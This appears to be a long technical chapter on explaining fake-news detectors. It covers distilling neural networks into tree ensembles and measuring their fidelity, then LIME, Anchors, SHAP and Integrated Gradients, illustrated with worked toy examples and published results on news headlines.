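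With a threshold of 0.5, the one-tree student gives the same label as the teacher for A, B, E and F, a fidelity of 67%. Both models have an accuracy of 83%, but the teacher misclassifies C and the student misclassifies D, so equal accuracy doesn't show that one model copies the other. The second tree raises fidelity to 83% but lowers accuracy to 67%, because the student now also reproduces the teacher's mistake on C.

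Agreement of 67% also sounds better than it is. Each model labels half of the items as fake, so they would agree on half of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.67-0.50}{1-0.50}\approx 0.33$$

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if its kappa is at least 0.8, its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's, and its scores have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's. The one-tree student meets the accuracy criterion but fails the other two, with a correlation of 0.68.

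### How "Statement" comes out on top

Yang and colleagues obtained MIMIC's bars, with "Statement" as the longest, from the "node importance" of each attribute but give no formula. The usual calculation credits every split with the amount by which it reduces the squared error, and adds up the credits over all trees. For an attribute $a$ that several inputs represent,

$$I_a=\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{\text{splits on inputs of } a}\left(E_{\text{before}}-E_{\text{after}}\right)$$

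where $E$ is the sum of squared errors. In the toy student, the statement gets 0.24 and the speaker 0.17, or 58% and 42% of the total. XGBoost can also count splits, which would give 50% each.

These shares are global, but both systems present importance as an explanation of a single prediction. A local version can be calculated by following one item through the trees and recording how far each split moves its score. For item C, the score starts at 0.50, rises by 0.20 because of the statement and falls by 0.24 because of the speaker, ending at 0.46. The speaker matters most for this item, although the statement matters most overall. Unlike the global shares, local values can be positive or negative. Neither paper explains how it derived a value for one item from the trees, so a user can't know which of these quantities a bar represents.

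A bigger problem is that the trees may split on numbers nobody can interpret. MIMIC represents words with GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings, and so does the assistant's mimic model. If the trees receive these vectors, as the teacher does, a typical split tests whether dimension 47 of the statement's vector is above 0.1. The individual dimensions are largely arbitrary because GloVe's training depends only on the dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together gives every dimension new values but leaves those products unchanged.

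Adding up the splits by attribute hides the problem but doesn't solve it, so the bars can't show what in the statement mattered. The mask claim could have a path such as "the topic is health, the text contains 'toxicity'" only if the trees took the presence of words as input. The trees of Che and colleagues were readable in this sense because doctors understand inputs such as airway pressure.

The sum may also favour attributes that have more inputs. On the training items, even a split on pure noise usually reduces the error a little, so an attribute with hundreds of dimensions has more chances to collect credit than one with a single value. And importance to the trees differs from usefulness for spotting fake news. The assistant's mimic model takes headlines, articles and sources as input and reaches 72.08%. Another of the four detectors reaches 72.00% from the headlines alone. The test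 set has only about 460 headlines, which makes the standard error about two points, so the mimic model may have gained nothing from articles and sources, however large their shares in the chart. (A detector of a different design that also uses the articles reached 76.04%, so they may contain something that the trees missed.)

The source's share is also hard to interpret because of how the training articles were labelled. Mohseni and colleagues collected 30,599 articles by searching Google for 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes, and gave each article the label of the headline used to find it. An article that debunks a false rumour therefore counts as fake in the training data. If the chart shows that the source mattered, the reason may only be that the publisher often writes about rumours.

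### Which model do the trees describe?

Yang and colleagues don't state whether MIMIC's score comes from the teacher or the student. Their description suggests the student, since each path in the tree diagrams ends in a contribution to the score. If the student produces the score, the trees are a built-in explanation, however well they copied the network, because the network is no longer used. If the teacher produces it, a path explains the score only as far as the student reproduces the teacher's predictions.

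Suppose the teacher gives the mask claim a score of 0.75 and the student's trees give it 0.31. If the system uses the student's verdict, the claim passes as true, and the paths show why. If it uses the teacher's, the user sees "probably fake" next to 80 paths that lead to the opposite verdict. The interface should at least withhold the explanation in such cases, which is easy because both scores are available.

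If the student makes the predictions, the teacher may seem unnecessary, since the same trees could learn directly from the true labels. Che and colleagues compared the two approaches for predicting death and for predicting a bad outcome on the ventilator. All six of their boosted students ranked patients better than directly trained trees when predicting death, but only three did when predicting ventilator outcomes. Most differences were smaller than the variation between test splits. Neither fake news team reports such a comparison or its teacher's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the copying helped.

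Neither team reports fidelity, and it can't be calculated from accuracy. If MIMIC's teacher and student were both 67.1% accurate, they could agree on anywhere from 34% of the items (if they were never wrong about the same item) to 100%.

### How far students depart from their teachers

The best evidence on text comes from Stanton and colleagues. They trained recurrent networks to label film reviews as positive or negative, then trained a student network with the same architecture to copy either one network or the average of several.

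| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Three networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

The accuracies of teacher and student are never more than about one percentage point apart, yet the two disagree on 9% to 14% of the reviews. In the first row, the student could in principle have matched its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. Instead it was slightly more accurate than the teacher, which shows that it was not an exact copy.

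Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause in experiments on images. Larger students and more data helped only a little, but starting the student's weights part of the way towards the teacher's finished weights raised agreement to nearly 100%. They concluded that training usually gets stuck at a poor solution. Trees have no such weights, so this diagnosis doesn't carry over to MIMIC. But a tree with eight end points can output only eight different values, so it would be surprising if 80 such trees copied a network much better than a second network of the same design could.

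Even the agreement in the last column may overstate how well the student copied the teacher, because two good models agree on many items just by both being right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained another student on a different, independent teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. On images, this agreement was often nearly as high as that of the student trained to copy the first teacher. The equivalent test for MIMIC would be to train 80 trees on the true labels and measure how often they agree with the network.

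Later work supports this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of training data and found that fidelity was always below 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance, so a student's good results on a task are poor evidence that it copies its teacher faithfully. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) had already argued that there is no guarantee a simple model can imitate a deep one at all.

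In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numerical values. Some surrogates had high fidelity but missed what made the network better than a simple model, and several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This may be because most of a network's predictions are easy to copy, while its advantage comes from the rest.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of items from agreement on every possible input, and the usual training on soft labels is meant to achieve only the first. A MIMIC student tested on PolitiFact claims from 2018 could behave quite differently from its teacher on claims about a new virus. Fidelity can also vary within one tree. For each end point, *ReasonX* (2026) estimates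 the probability that the original model gives the same label there. In the toy student with one tree, that probability would be two thirds for either group. A user of XFake would learn more from a path shown with this probability than from the path alone.

Even a tree that matched the network's output on every input would not explain how the network works. Frosst and Hinton write that their tree copies the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way". They saw this as an advantage because they considered it hopeless to understand the network through its individual units. But a faithful explanation has to show how the detector reached its score, and the tree shows how a different model reached a similar score.

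### Distillation in 2026

Recent fake news detectors still use teacher and student models, but mostly to improve accuracy. *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026) trains its student on the true labels and on two teachers, one for the content of a post and one for how it spread. In *LLM-MRD* (2026), a student learns to predict the difference between its own representation of a news item and the one derived from its teacher's reasoning. Both students are neural networks, as hard to interpret as MIMIC's teacher. Decision trees no longer seem to be a common choice of student.

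In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used readable rules to copy language models they had trained for tasks other than fake news detection, such as recognising spam, toxic comments and sarcasm. The dimensions of a model's internal states have no names, so they translated the states into words from the model's vocabulary. Each of 16 variables records whether a certain word, such as "bad", appears in this translation, and a weighted sum of the variables gives the label. On average over six tasks, the rules gave the same label as the model for 88.8% of new texts, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam.

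Gao and colleagues also checked 281 texts that the model had labelled wrongly, and the rules made the same mistake on only 66.2% of them. On the rest, the rules gave the right label and so couldn't account for the model's error. This is a serious weakness, because people are most likely to want an explanation when a detector is wrong, for instance when it has flagged a true story. Fake news researchers could easily run this test on their own student models, since it needs only the labels from both models and the true labels.

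The variables' names are less informative than they look. On average, the word a variable is named after appeared in the text only about 10% of the times the variable was active. In a tweet that called a film "soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active at "soooo". The variable probably stands for something like strong feeling, but a reader who sees "amazing" in the explanation of a negative label will be puzzled.

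In a further experiment, a small network predicted the 16 variables directly from the text, and the same fixed rules turned them into a label. When Gao and colleagues trained this network to match the original model's verdicts as well as its variables, average fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the match with the original variables got worse (from 0.686 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect). So a copy can reach higher fidelity while reproducing the model's internal evidence less accurately, and readers couldn't tell this from the fidelity figure alone.

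### Can anyone read 80 trees?

A single small tree is easy to read. In a user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), people who knew some programming answered questions about a tree that copied a model of diabetes risk, and 91% got one of the questions right. The tree's inputs were facts about patients.

Eighty trees are hard to follow. Yang and colleagues don't give the depth of theirs, but if each path has at most three splits, as in the students of Che and colleagues, each tree has up to eight end points. The whole student then has up to 640 rules, with up to 240 conditions to check for one claim. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) quotes Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, as calling it "a Herculean task" to understand how 100 trees produce a vote. XFake lets users expand and collapse each tree,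 which helps with one tree at a time. But the score is a sum over all the trees, so if a path pushes towards "fake" in one tree, several others may cancel it out.

Ensembles of trees are hard for computers to analyze as well. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as whether the speaker and the context determine the label regardless of the other inputs. An algorithm can answer this quickly for a single tree. For ensembles, even of tiny trees, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. It becomes manageable when there are only a few trees, but 80 is probably too many.

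One could try to replace the 80 trees with a single tree. Che and colleagues also trained single-tree students, but these ranked patients worse than the boosted students in all 12 comparisons, by margins that ranged from slight to large. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, construct the smallest single tree that gives the same label as an ensemble for every possible input, though the ensemble itself may still differ from the neural network it was trained to copy. In the worst case, the tree's depth is the sum of the depths of the original trees, which would be 240 here, but Vidal and colleagues usually found much smaller trees. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that some ensembles are exponentially smaller than any single tree that gives the same labels.

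Accepting some loss of accuracy works better. Liu and colleagues predicted household income from survey answers with 500 trees, equivalent to 32,000 rules. The trees together explained 55% of the variation in new data, while a single tree explained 28%. They then selected and shortened rules from the ensemble until only ten were left, and these still explained 50%. Someone could do the same with MIMIC's trees and show users ten rules instead of 80 diagrams, provided that the inputs were understandable, such as the speaker's record or the words of the claim. With GloVe vectors, the rules would still refer to vector dimensions, such as dimension 47, that users can't interpret.

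## Changing the words of a headline: LIME and Anchors

A student model has to copy a detector on all news, but explaining a single score takes only a much smaller model that matches the detector on altered versions of the same text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only a classifier's scores, so it works with any classifier. It became one of the most popular explanation methods in machine learning, and Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that cite it in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a second method, which looks for a few words that are enough to determine the verdict.

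Szczepański, Pawlicki and colleagues (2021), in *New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection*, applied LIME and Anchors to two detectors that read only headlines. One uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, and labelled 98% of its test headlines correctly. The other is a recurrent network that was 92% accurate on a different dataset. Both models are tiny by today's standards, neither looks up evidence, and the 98% comes from ISOT headlines, where all the real news is from Reuters. But LIME and Anchors are still widely used, and it is easy to see what they do on short headlines.

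### A linear model around one headline

LIME treats a headline as a list of words, each either present or absent. It explains a score in five steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the headline (5,000 by default) and delete random words from each.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as more words are missing.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, with one coefficient per word, so that the copies closest to the original count most.
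5. Show the words with the largest coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the detector, $z$ is an altered copy of the headline $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain. The candidates $g$ are linear models. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by ruling out explanations that exceed a word limit. Szczepański and colleagues set the limit to five.

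The weight $\pi_x(z)$ depends only on how many words are missing, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) show in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. If $s$ of the headline's $d$ distinct words are gone, it is

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight shrinks. The default is 0.25.

Deleting words one by one would understate the importance of two suspicious words if either were enough for the verdict, as happened with the two features in the toy version of PERT. LIME avoids this by deleting many words at once. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models whose important words they knew, and it found more than 90% of them. A procedure that removed one word after another did much worse on decision trees because it understated such words.

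### Three words, eight maskings

As an example, an invented detector scores the headline "Masks cause toxicity". It gives an empty text a score of 0.20 and adds 0.10 each for "masks" and "toxicity". "Cause" adds nothing by itself, but "cause" and "toxicity" together add another 0.40. There are only eight ways to mask or keep three words, so we can use every combination once instead of drawing 5,000 at random.

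| Words left | Detector's score | Weight | Score from the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| masks cause toxicity | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| masks cause | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| masks toxicity | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| cause toxicity | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| masks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| cause | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| toxicity | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| (nothing) | 0.20 | 0.0003 | −0.05 |

The best-fitting linear model is

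$$g=-0.05+0.10\,\text{masks}+0.31\,\text{cause}+0.41\,\text{toxicity}$$

LIME gives "masks" the right weight, but its linear model has no term for the joint effect of the other two words. It splits that effect equally, adding 0.31 to each word's weight, and lowers the constant to compensate. A reader who sees "cause +0.31" will think the word itself raises the detector's fake-news score, but "masks cause" gets the same score as "masks".

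The 0.31 also depends on the weights. If all eight maskings counted equally, "cause" would get 0.20. If only the closest ones counted, it would approach 0.40, which is how much the score falls when only "cause" is masked. All of these numbers are valid, but they measure slightly different things, and which one the user sees depends on the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

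Their analysis also has good news for LIME. Words that a simple model ignores get coefficients close to zero. For a linear model on word counts, like the toy detector at the start (before it converts its sum to a probability), each coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution, so the ranking is right. And if a model outputs 1 only when $p$ particular words are all present, each of them gets roughly

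$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

when the text is long and the bandwidth large. That is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two and 0.3 for each of three. LIME does find the words in such a combination, but the user can't see that they only work together.

A user can at least check how well the linear model fits. Here it accounts for 88% of the weighted variation in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing an estimate of fit next to the explanation, because a detector may be far from linear even for texts close to the one being explained. Szczepański and colleagues don't report such an estimate.

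### A rule that is enough

Anchors looks for the combination itself. An anchor is a set of words $A$ from the headline such that the detector almost always gives the same label as long as these words stay, whatever happens to the others:

$$\text{prec}(A)=P\left(f(z)=f(x)\mid A \text{ is in } z\right)\ge\tau$$

In this formula $f$ stands for the label, not the score. The threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.95.

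With the same invented scores and a cutoff of 0.5, only two of the eight maskings count as fake, "masks cause toxicity" and "cause toxicity". Keeping "toxicity" and masking each of the other two words with probability 0.5 gives "fake" half of the time, a precision of 0.5. "Cause" also has a precision of 0.5, and "masks" has only 0.25. The rule "cause AND toxicity" has a precision of 1, so it is the anchor. It shows that the "fake" label requires both words, which LIME's coefficients obscured.

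The complete headline is always an anchor too, but a useless one, because the rule would apply to almost no other text. So Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the anchor with the largest coverage, the share of altered texts to which it applies. Both words of "cause AND toxicity" remain in a quarter of the random maskings, while the full headline remains in an eighth. There are too many possible rules to check them all, so the search starts with an empty rule, adds one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. It uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to have higher coverage.

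Such rules are appealing because people know when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what a classifier would do with new cases, and to answer only when they were very confident. On income data, after one explanation, students with an anchor were right every time and those with LIME 68% of the time, but the students with anchors answered only 43% of the questions, compared with 89% for those with LIME. After a second explanation, the difference in precision disappeared on these data (87% with anchors, 90% with LIME), but on data about released prisoners precision was much higher with anchors (96% against 73%).

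### Four headlines and DistilBERT

Szczepański and colleagues explained four headlines per detector, two that it had labelled correctly and two that it had not. A positive weight pushes towards "fake". These are the results for DistilBERT:

| Headline | True label | Fake score | LIME's five words | Anchor (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI NEW YORK FIELD OFFICE Just Gave A Wake Up Call To Hillary Clinton | fake | 0.97 | Gave +0.28, Just +0.25, A +0.23, Hillary +0.21, Clinton +0.17 | none found |
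| Turkey-backed rebels in Syria put IS jihadists through rehab | real | 0.00 | Turkey −0.02, Syria −0.02, in −0.01, backed −0.01, jihadist −0.01 | rehab, Turkey, through (1.00) |
| Trump looms behind both Obama and Haley speeches | real | 0.58 | and +0.17, Obama +0.16, Haley +0.13, looms −0.05, behind +0.05 | and, Obama (0.96) |
| Pope Francis Demands Christians Apologize For Marginalizing LGBT People | fake | 0.29 | For −0.10, Pope −0.08, People +0.08, Marginalizing +0.08, LGBT +0.04 | Francis, Pope, a blank space, For, Apologize, Christians, Demands (1.00) |

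"Just", "Gave" and "A" account for most of the FBI headline's fake-news score. The capitals have no effect, because the program converts everything to lower case first. LIME's linear model predicts that deleting these three words would lower the score from 0.97 to 0.21, so the headline would be classified as real news. The five weights add up to 1.14, which is more than the score, so the linear model must have a constant below zero, as in the toy example. I suspect the cause is also the same, namely that the detector reacts to "just gave a" as a phrase.

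This is useful to know because clickbait often uses such phrases, and this detector would probably also flag a true headline with the same wording. LIME shows which words affect the score, but it can't show why the claim is false. That depends on what the FBI's New York office did or didn't do. The detector has no information about that, so masking words in its input can't reveal any.

The headline about Trump, Obama and Haley is true, but the detector narrowly misclassified it as fake. The word with the most weight is "and". Without it, the linear model predicts a score of 0.41, which would have given the right label. Szczepański and colleagues attribute the mistake to the names, since some of the fake news in the dataset was about these people. The names may be part of the reason, but they don't discuss "and". With the Turkish headline, they consider "rehab" and "through" possible by-products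 of the search and take "Turkey" seriously because LIME also lists it, with a weight of 0.02. Keeping the words that make sense and discarding the rest is a natural way to read such lists, but it will always produce a plausible explanation, whatever the detector does.

For the headline about the Pope, the Anchors rule requires six of the nine words and a stray blank. The three words it leaves out, "Marginalizing", "LGBT" and "People", are the ones that push towards "fake" according to LIME. The two methods agree here because the verdict was "real", and masking words that push towards "fake" won't overturn it. The rule doesn't support Szczepański and colleagues' conclusion that these three words have no impact, because it only concerns the label, and the score can change a lot without crossing 0.5.

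### Four headlines and a recurrent network

| Headline | True label | Fake score | LIME's five words | Anchor (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikileaks List Exposes at Least 65 Corporate 'Presstitutes' Who Colluded to Hide Clinton's Crimes | fake | 1.00 | Exposes +0.02, Wikileaks +0.02, Presstitutes +0.01, Colluded −0.01, Least −0.01 | Clinton, Presstitutes (0.96) |
| Senate Formally Takes Up Gorsuch Nomination, and Braces for Turmoil - The New York Times | real | 0.00 | York −0.13, Gorsuch −0.12, Nomination −0.09, Times −0.07, Turmoil −0.05 | none found |
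| Alyssa Milano: Up to Women to Remove Trump from Office | real | 0.95 | Milano +0.07, Trump −0.04, Alyssa −0.03, Remove −0.03, Office −0.03 | Milano, Women, Up (0.98) |
| … Bill Clinton Encourages Mistress to Hide His Role in Securing Her a State Job | fake | 0.11 | Securing −0.48, Role −0.42, Bill −0.20, Mistress +0.13, Clinton +0.11 | Role (1.00) |

In the Senate headline, "York" and "Times" come from the newspaper's name, which the dataset's makers had left at the end. The label is correct, but anyone could add that name to an invented story. LIME is good at exposing this kind of weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" from the message headers.

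The Wikileaks headline shows why the words LIME highlights should be read together with their weights. Szczepański and colleagues call "Exposes", "Wikileaks" and "Presstitutes" the most impactful words, in line with expectations. Their weights add up to only 0.05, so the linear model would still give the headline 0.95 without all three. For the Milano headline, the five weights add up to −0.06, so on balance they count against the verdict of "fake", which the detector gave with 95% confidence. In both cases, the linear model's constant, which LIME's display of words leaves out, accounts for nearly the whole score.

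Later studies produce similar lists. *Truth Is All You Need* (2025) applies LIME to a BERT detector that is 97.66% accurate on Covid-19 news. For one item the detector labels as fake, LIME gives large positive weights to "Chinese", "Islam" and "muslim", and even "to" counts towards "fake". The paper attributes these weights to the frequent use of such words in misinformation meant to create fear, and concludes that the analysis increases confidence in the model. I would conclude nearly the opposite, because if the weights hold beyond this one item, the detector is more likely to flag a true report as fake when it mentions Muslims.

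### The trouble with masked sentences

Removing words from a headline can leave text that no longer reads like one. Without "and", the sentence about the speeches reads "Trump looms behind both Obama Haley speeches", and other copies in LIME's sample have only two or three words left. LIME fits its model to the scores of these copies even though, like the impossible word-class ratios in PERT, they resemble nothing in the training data.

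Anchors usually replaces words instead of deleting them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe using similar words of the same grammatical type, which gives readable sentences. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the standard software instead gives each word outside the rule a one-half chance of being replaced with "UNK", for "unknown". They warn that the resulting sentences are meaningless and can fool a classifier. Szczepański and colleagues also used "UNK".

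This may explain their oddest result, which is that Anchors very often found no rule for headlines that DistilBERT labelled as fake. The Alan Turing Institute lists an overly strict precision threshold among the reasons for such failures, but strictness alone should produce a long rule rather than none, because the complete headline always meets the threshold. Another possibility is that no word had to stay to keep the label. If DistilBERT treats "UNK" itself as a sign of fake news, a headline labelled fake remains so when "UNK" replaces many of its words, and the empty rule already meets the threshold.

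All four DistilBERT headlines fit this guess:

- The FBI headline needs no rule, although LIME, which deletes words by default, gives several of them large weights.
- The Turkish headline needs three words to stay "real", although deleting words hardly affects its score.
- The Pope headline, also labelled "real", needs almost all of its words.
- The Trump headline needs only two words to stay "fake". At 0.58 it is close to the cutoff, where Ribeiro and colleagues expect long and very specific rules.

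Four headlines are too few to settle the matter, and the recurrent network doesn't show this pattern, since its missing rule belongs to a real headline. That network's program removes very common words from the text before passing it on, and the usual list of such words includes "up", yet "Up" is part of the Milano rule. Lopardo and colleagues proved that words a classifier ignores stay out of the rule if the search is exhaustive and the classifier also ignores "UNK". Perhaps "Up" is in the rule only because masking it would have put an "UNK" where the network would otherwise have received no word. One could test this by giving both detectors a headline that consists only of "UNK" and looking at the scores.

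To keep the altered text fluent, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) retains some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. It needs only 20 altered versions per text. The paper compares the resulting explanations with the words that human annotators had marked as important. On film reviews, LIME-LLM ranked the marked words above the others 68% of the time, compared with about 51% for ordinary LIME and 50% for chance. The paper also tests the method on hate speech and ungrammatical sentences, but not on fake news.

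Fluent text is surely a better test of a detector than broken text. I'm less convinced by the comparison with annotators, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a detector relies on "A" and "and", a faithful explanation has to list them, even though no annotator would have marked them. Mihaila and colleagues also left out all texts that the classifier got wrong, where such words are most likely to matter. The explanation also depends partly on how well the language model chooses the filled-in words, because for half of the versions it is instructed to pick words that push the prediction towards a different label.

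### Different runs, different words

LIME masks words at random, so two runs on the same headline can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this, but later tests were less encouraging. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on one medical case, using the same model and 1,000 samples each time. Only three of the top five features came up consistently.

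Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the problem on text, using BERT, DistilBERT and a related model. They changed only the number of samples, between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. On two of their three collections of texts, the average similarity was 82% and 84%. On film reviews, which are longer, it was 71.5%. Explanations settled down as the number of samples grew, but for the reviews, anything below about 4,000 was unreliable. (Part of the difference may come from the small samples being poor, and not from the default being unstable.)

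Length matters because the number of possible maskings doubles with every added word. Mardaoui and Garreau prove a guarantee for LIME's coefficients, but the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This is a worst case. In their experiments on reviews with about 30 distinct words, the default settings gave coefficients close to the theoretical values. For an article with several hundred distinct words, I wouldn't rely on a single run.

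Headlines are an exception because they are short. The one about the Pope has nine words and therefore 512 possible maskings, so most of LIME's default 5,000 samples are repeats. For a headline with up to 12 distinct words, one can run the detector on every masking, as in the toy example. This takes fewer queries than the default and gives the same explanation every time, although the explanation still depends on the bandwidth and on what replaces the missing words.

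### The price of 5,000 queries

LIME spends almost all of its running time on running the detector. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (Patel, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.9 milliseconds per text for a DistilBERT detector and 30.7 for RoBERTa, a larger related model. 5,000 queries would therefore take about 70 seconds with DistilBERT and two and a half minutes with RoBERTa. A journalist who wants to understand one verdict can wait that long, but a platform that wanted to explain 10,000 posts a day would need about eight machines running continuously, even with DistilBERT. For Anchors, the number of queries varies with the text, and Ribeiro and colleagues report times from a few seconds to a few minutes.

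Using fewer samples reduces computation, but as *BayLIME* (2020) points out, it also makes repeated explanations less consistent. Mihaila and colleagues use only 20 queries to the detector, though they also need a large language model to write the 20 texts. For short headlines, the exhaustive calculation is the better choice, since DistilBERT would take about seven seconds to process all 512 maskings of the Pope headline.

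## Testing explanations by deleting the words they highlight

If LIME highlights "just", "gave" and "a" as the main reasons for a fake-news score, anyone can test that explanation by deleting those words and running the detector again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. Researchers have turned this check into numerical measures, and two groups published comparisons based on it in 2026. *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models* (Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues, January) compares LIME with Integrated Gradients on four detectors for Portuguese news. In March, Siwek and colleagues scored LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on two detectors for English articles.

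LIME gets its word weights from a linear model fitted to masked copies of the text. SHAP also uses masked copies but divides the score among the words by a different rule. Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's internals.

### SHAP: the average over all orders

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SHAP adds words to the text one at a time and credits each word with the resulting change in score. Since that change depends on which words are already there, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

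The invented detector that scored "Masks cause toxicity" gave an empty text 0.20, "cause" 0.20, "toxicity" 0.30 and "cause toxicity" 0.70. Two words can join in two orders:

| Order | "cause" adds | "toxicity" adds |
|---|---|---|
| cause, then toxicity | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.00 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 |
| toxicity, then cause | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

For a text of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

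$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(B_\pi\text{ and }i)-f(B_\pi)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!=1\times 2\times\dots\times n$ orders $\pi$, and $B_\pi$ contains the words that join before $i$ in that order.

The two averages and the 0.20 for the empty text add up to 0.70, the detector's score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. In the full headline, "masks" gets 0.10, which brings the total to 0.80. LIME's weights and constant for the same headline added up to only 0.77. SHAP's numbers are easier to interpret because they account for the whole difference between the empty text and the headline. But like LIME's weights, they split the joint effect of "cause" and "toxicity" between the two words.

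Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of dividing up the score has local accuracy and meets two further conditions: a missing word gets no credit, and a word doesn't lose credit when the model changes so that the word adds more to the score. The proof doesn't specify what "missing" means for a text. A program can delete a word, blank it out or replace it, and each choice can give different values.

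The exact calculation also becomes impractical for long texts, since even 20 words have about a million subsets. One shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different weights. It forces the linear model to match the detector on the full text and on an empty one, and it gives masked copies that keep very few or nearly all of the words more weight than the rest.

### Integrated Gradients: from an empty text to the full one

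A gradient measures how fast the score changes as one of the input numbers changes. Neural networks compute gradients during training, so they are easy to obtain, but they can miss important words when the detector is confident, because its score may barely respond to small changes. Weakening "toxicity" slightly might leave a score of 0.99 unchanged, even if deleting the word would make the score fall sharply.

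Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around this by adding up gradients along a straight path from an empty baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the detector's score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full text.

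For the two-word example, let $c$ and $t$ be the strengths of "cause" and "toxicity", from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function $0.20+0.10t+0.40ct$ reproduces all four scores. Its gradient for "cause" is $0.40t$, which grows from 0 to 0.40 along the path and averages 0.20. Its gradient for "toxicity" is $0.10+0.40c$, which averages 0.30, and both averages equal the SHAP values.

The methods don't always give the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

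In a real detector each word is a list of numbers, so the path passes through points between "nothing" and "toxicity" that don't correspond to any text. A program usually approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, then sums the results across each word's numbers. The attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but Siwek and colleagues use the same word for comprehensiveness, a deletion measure.

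### Four measures on one headline

*ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, gives the usual definitions of two deletion measures. Let $f$ be the probability of the label that the detector gave to the full text $x$, and $S_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked words. As *ERASER* (2019) defines them,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }S_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(\text{only }S_k)$$

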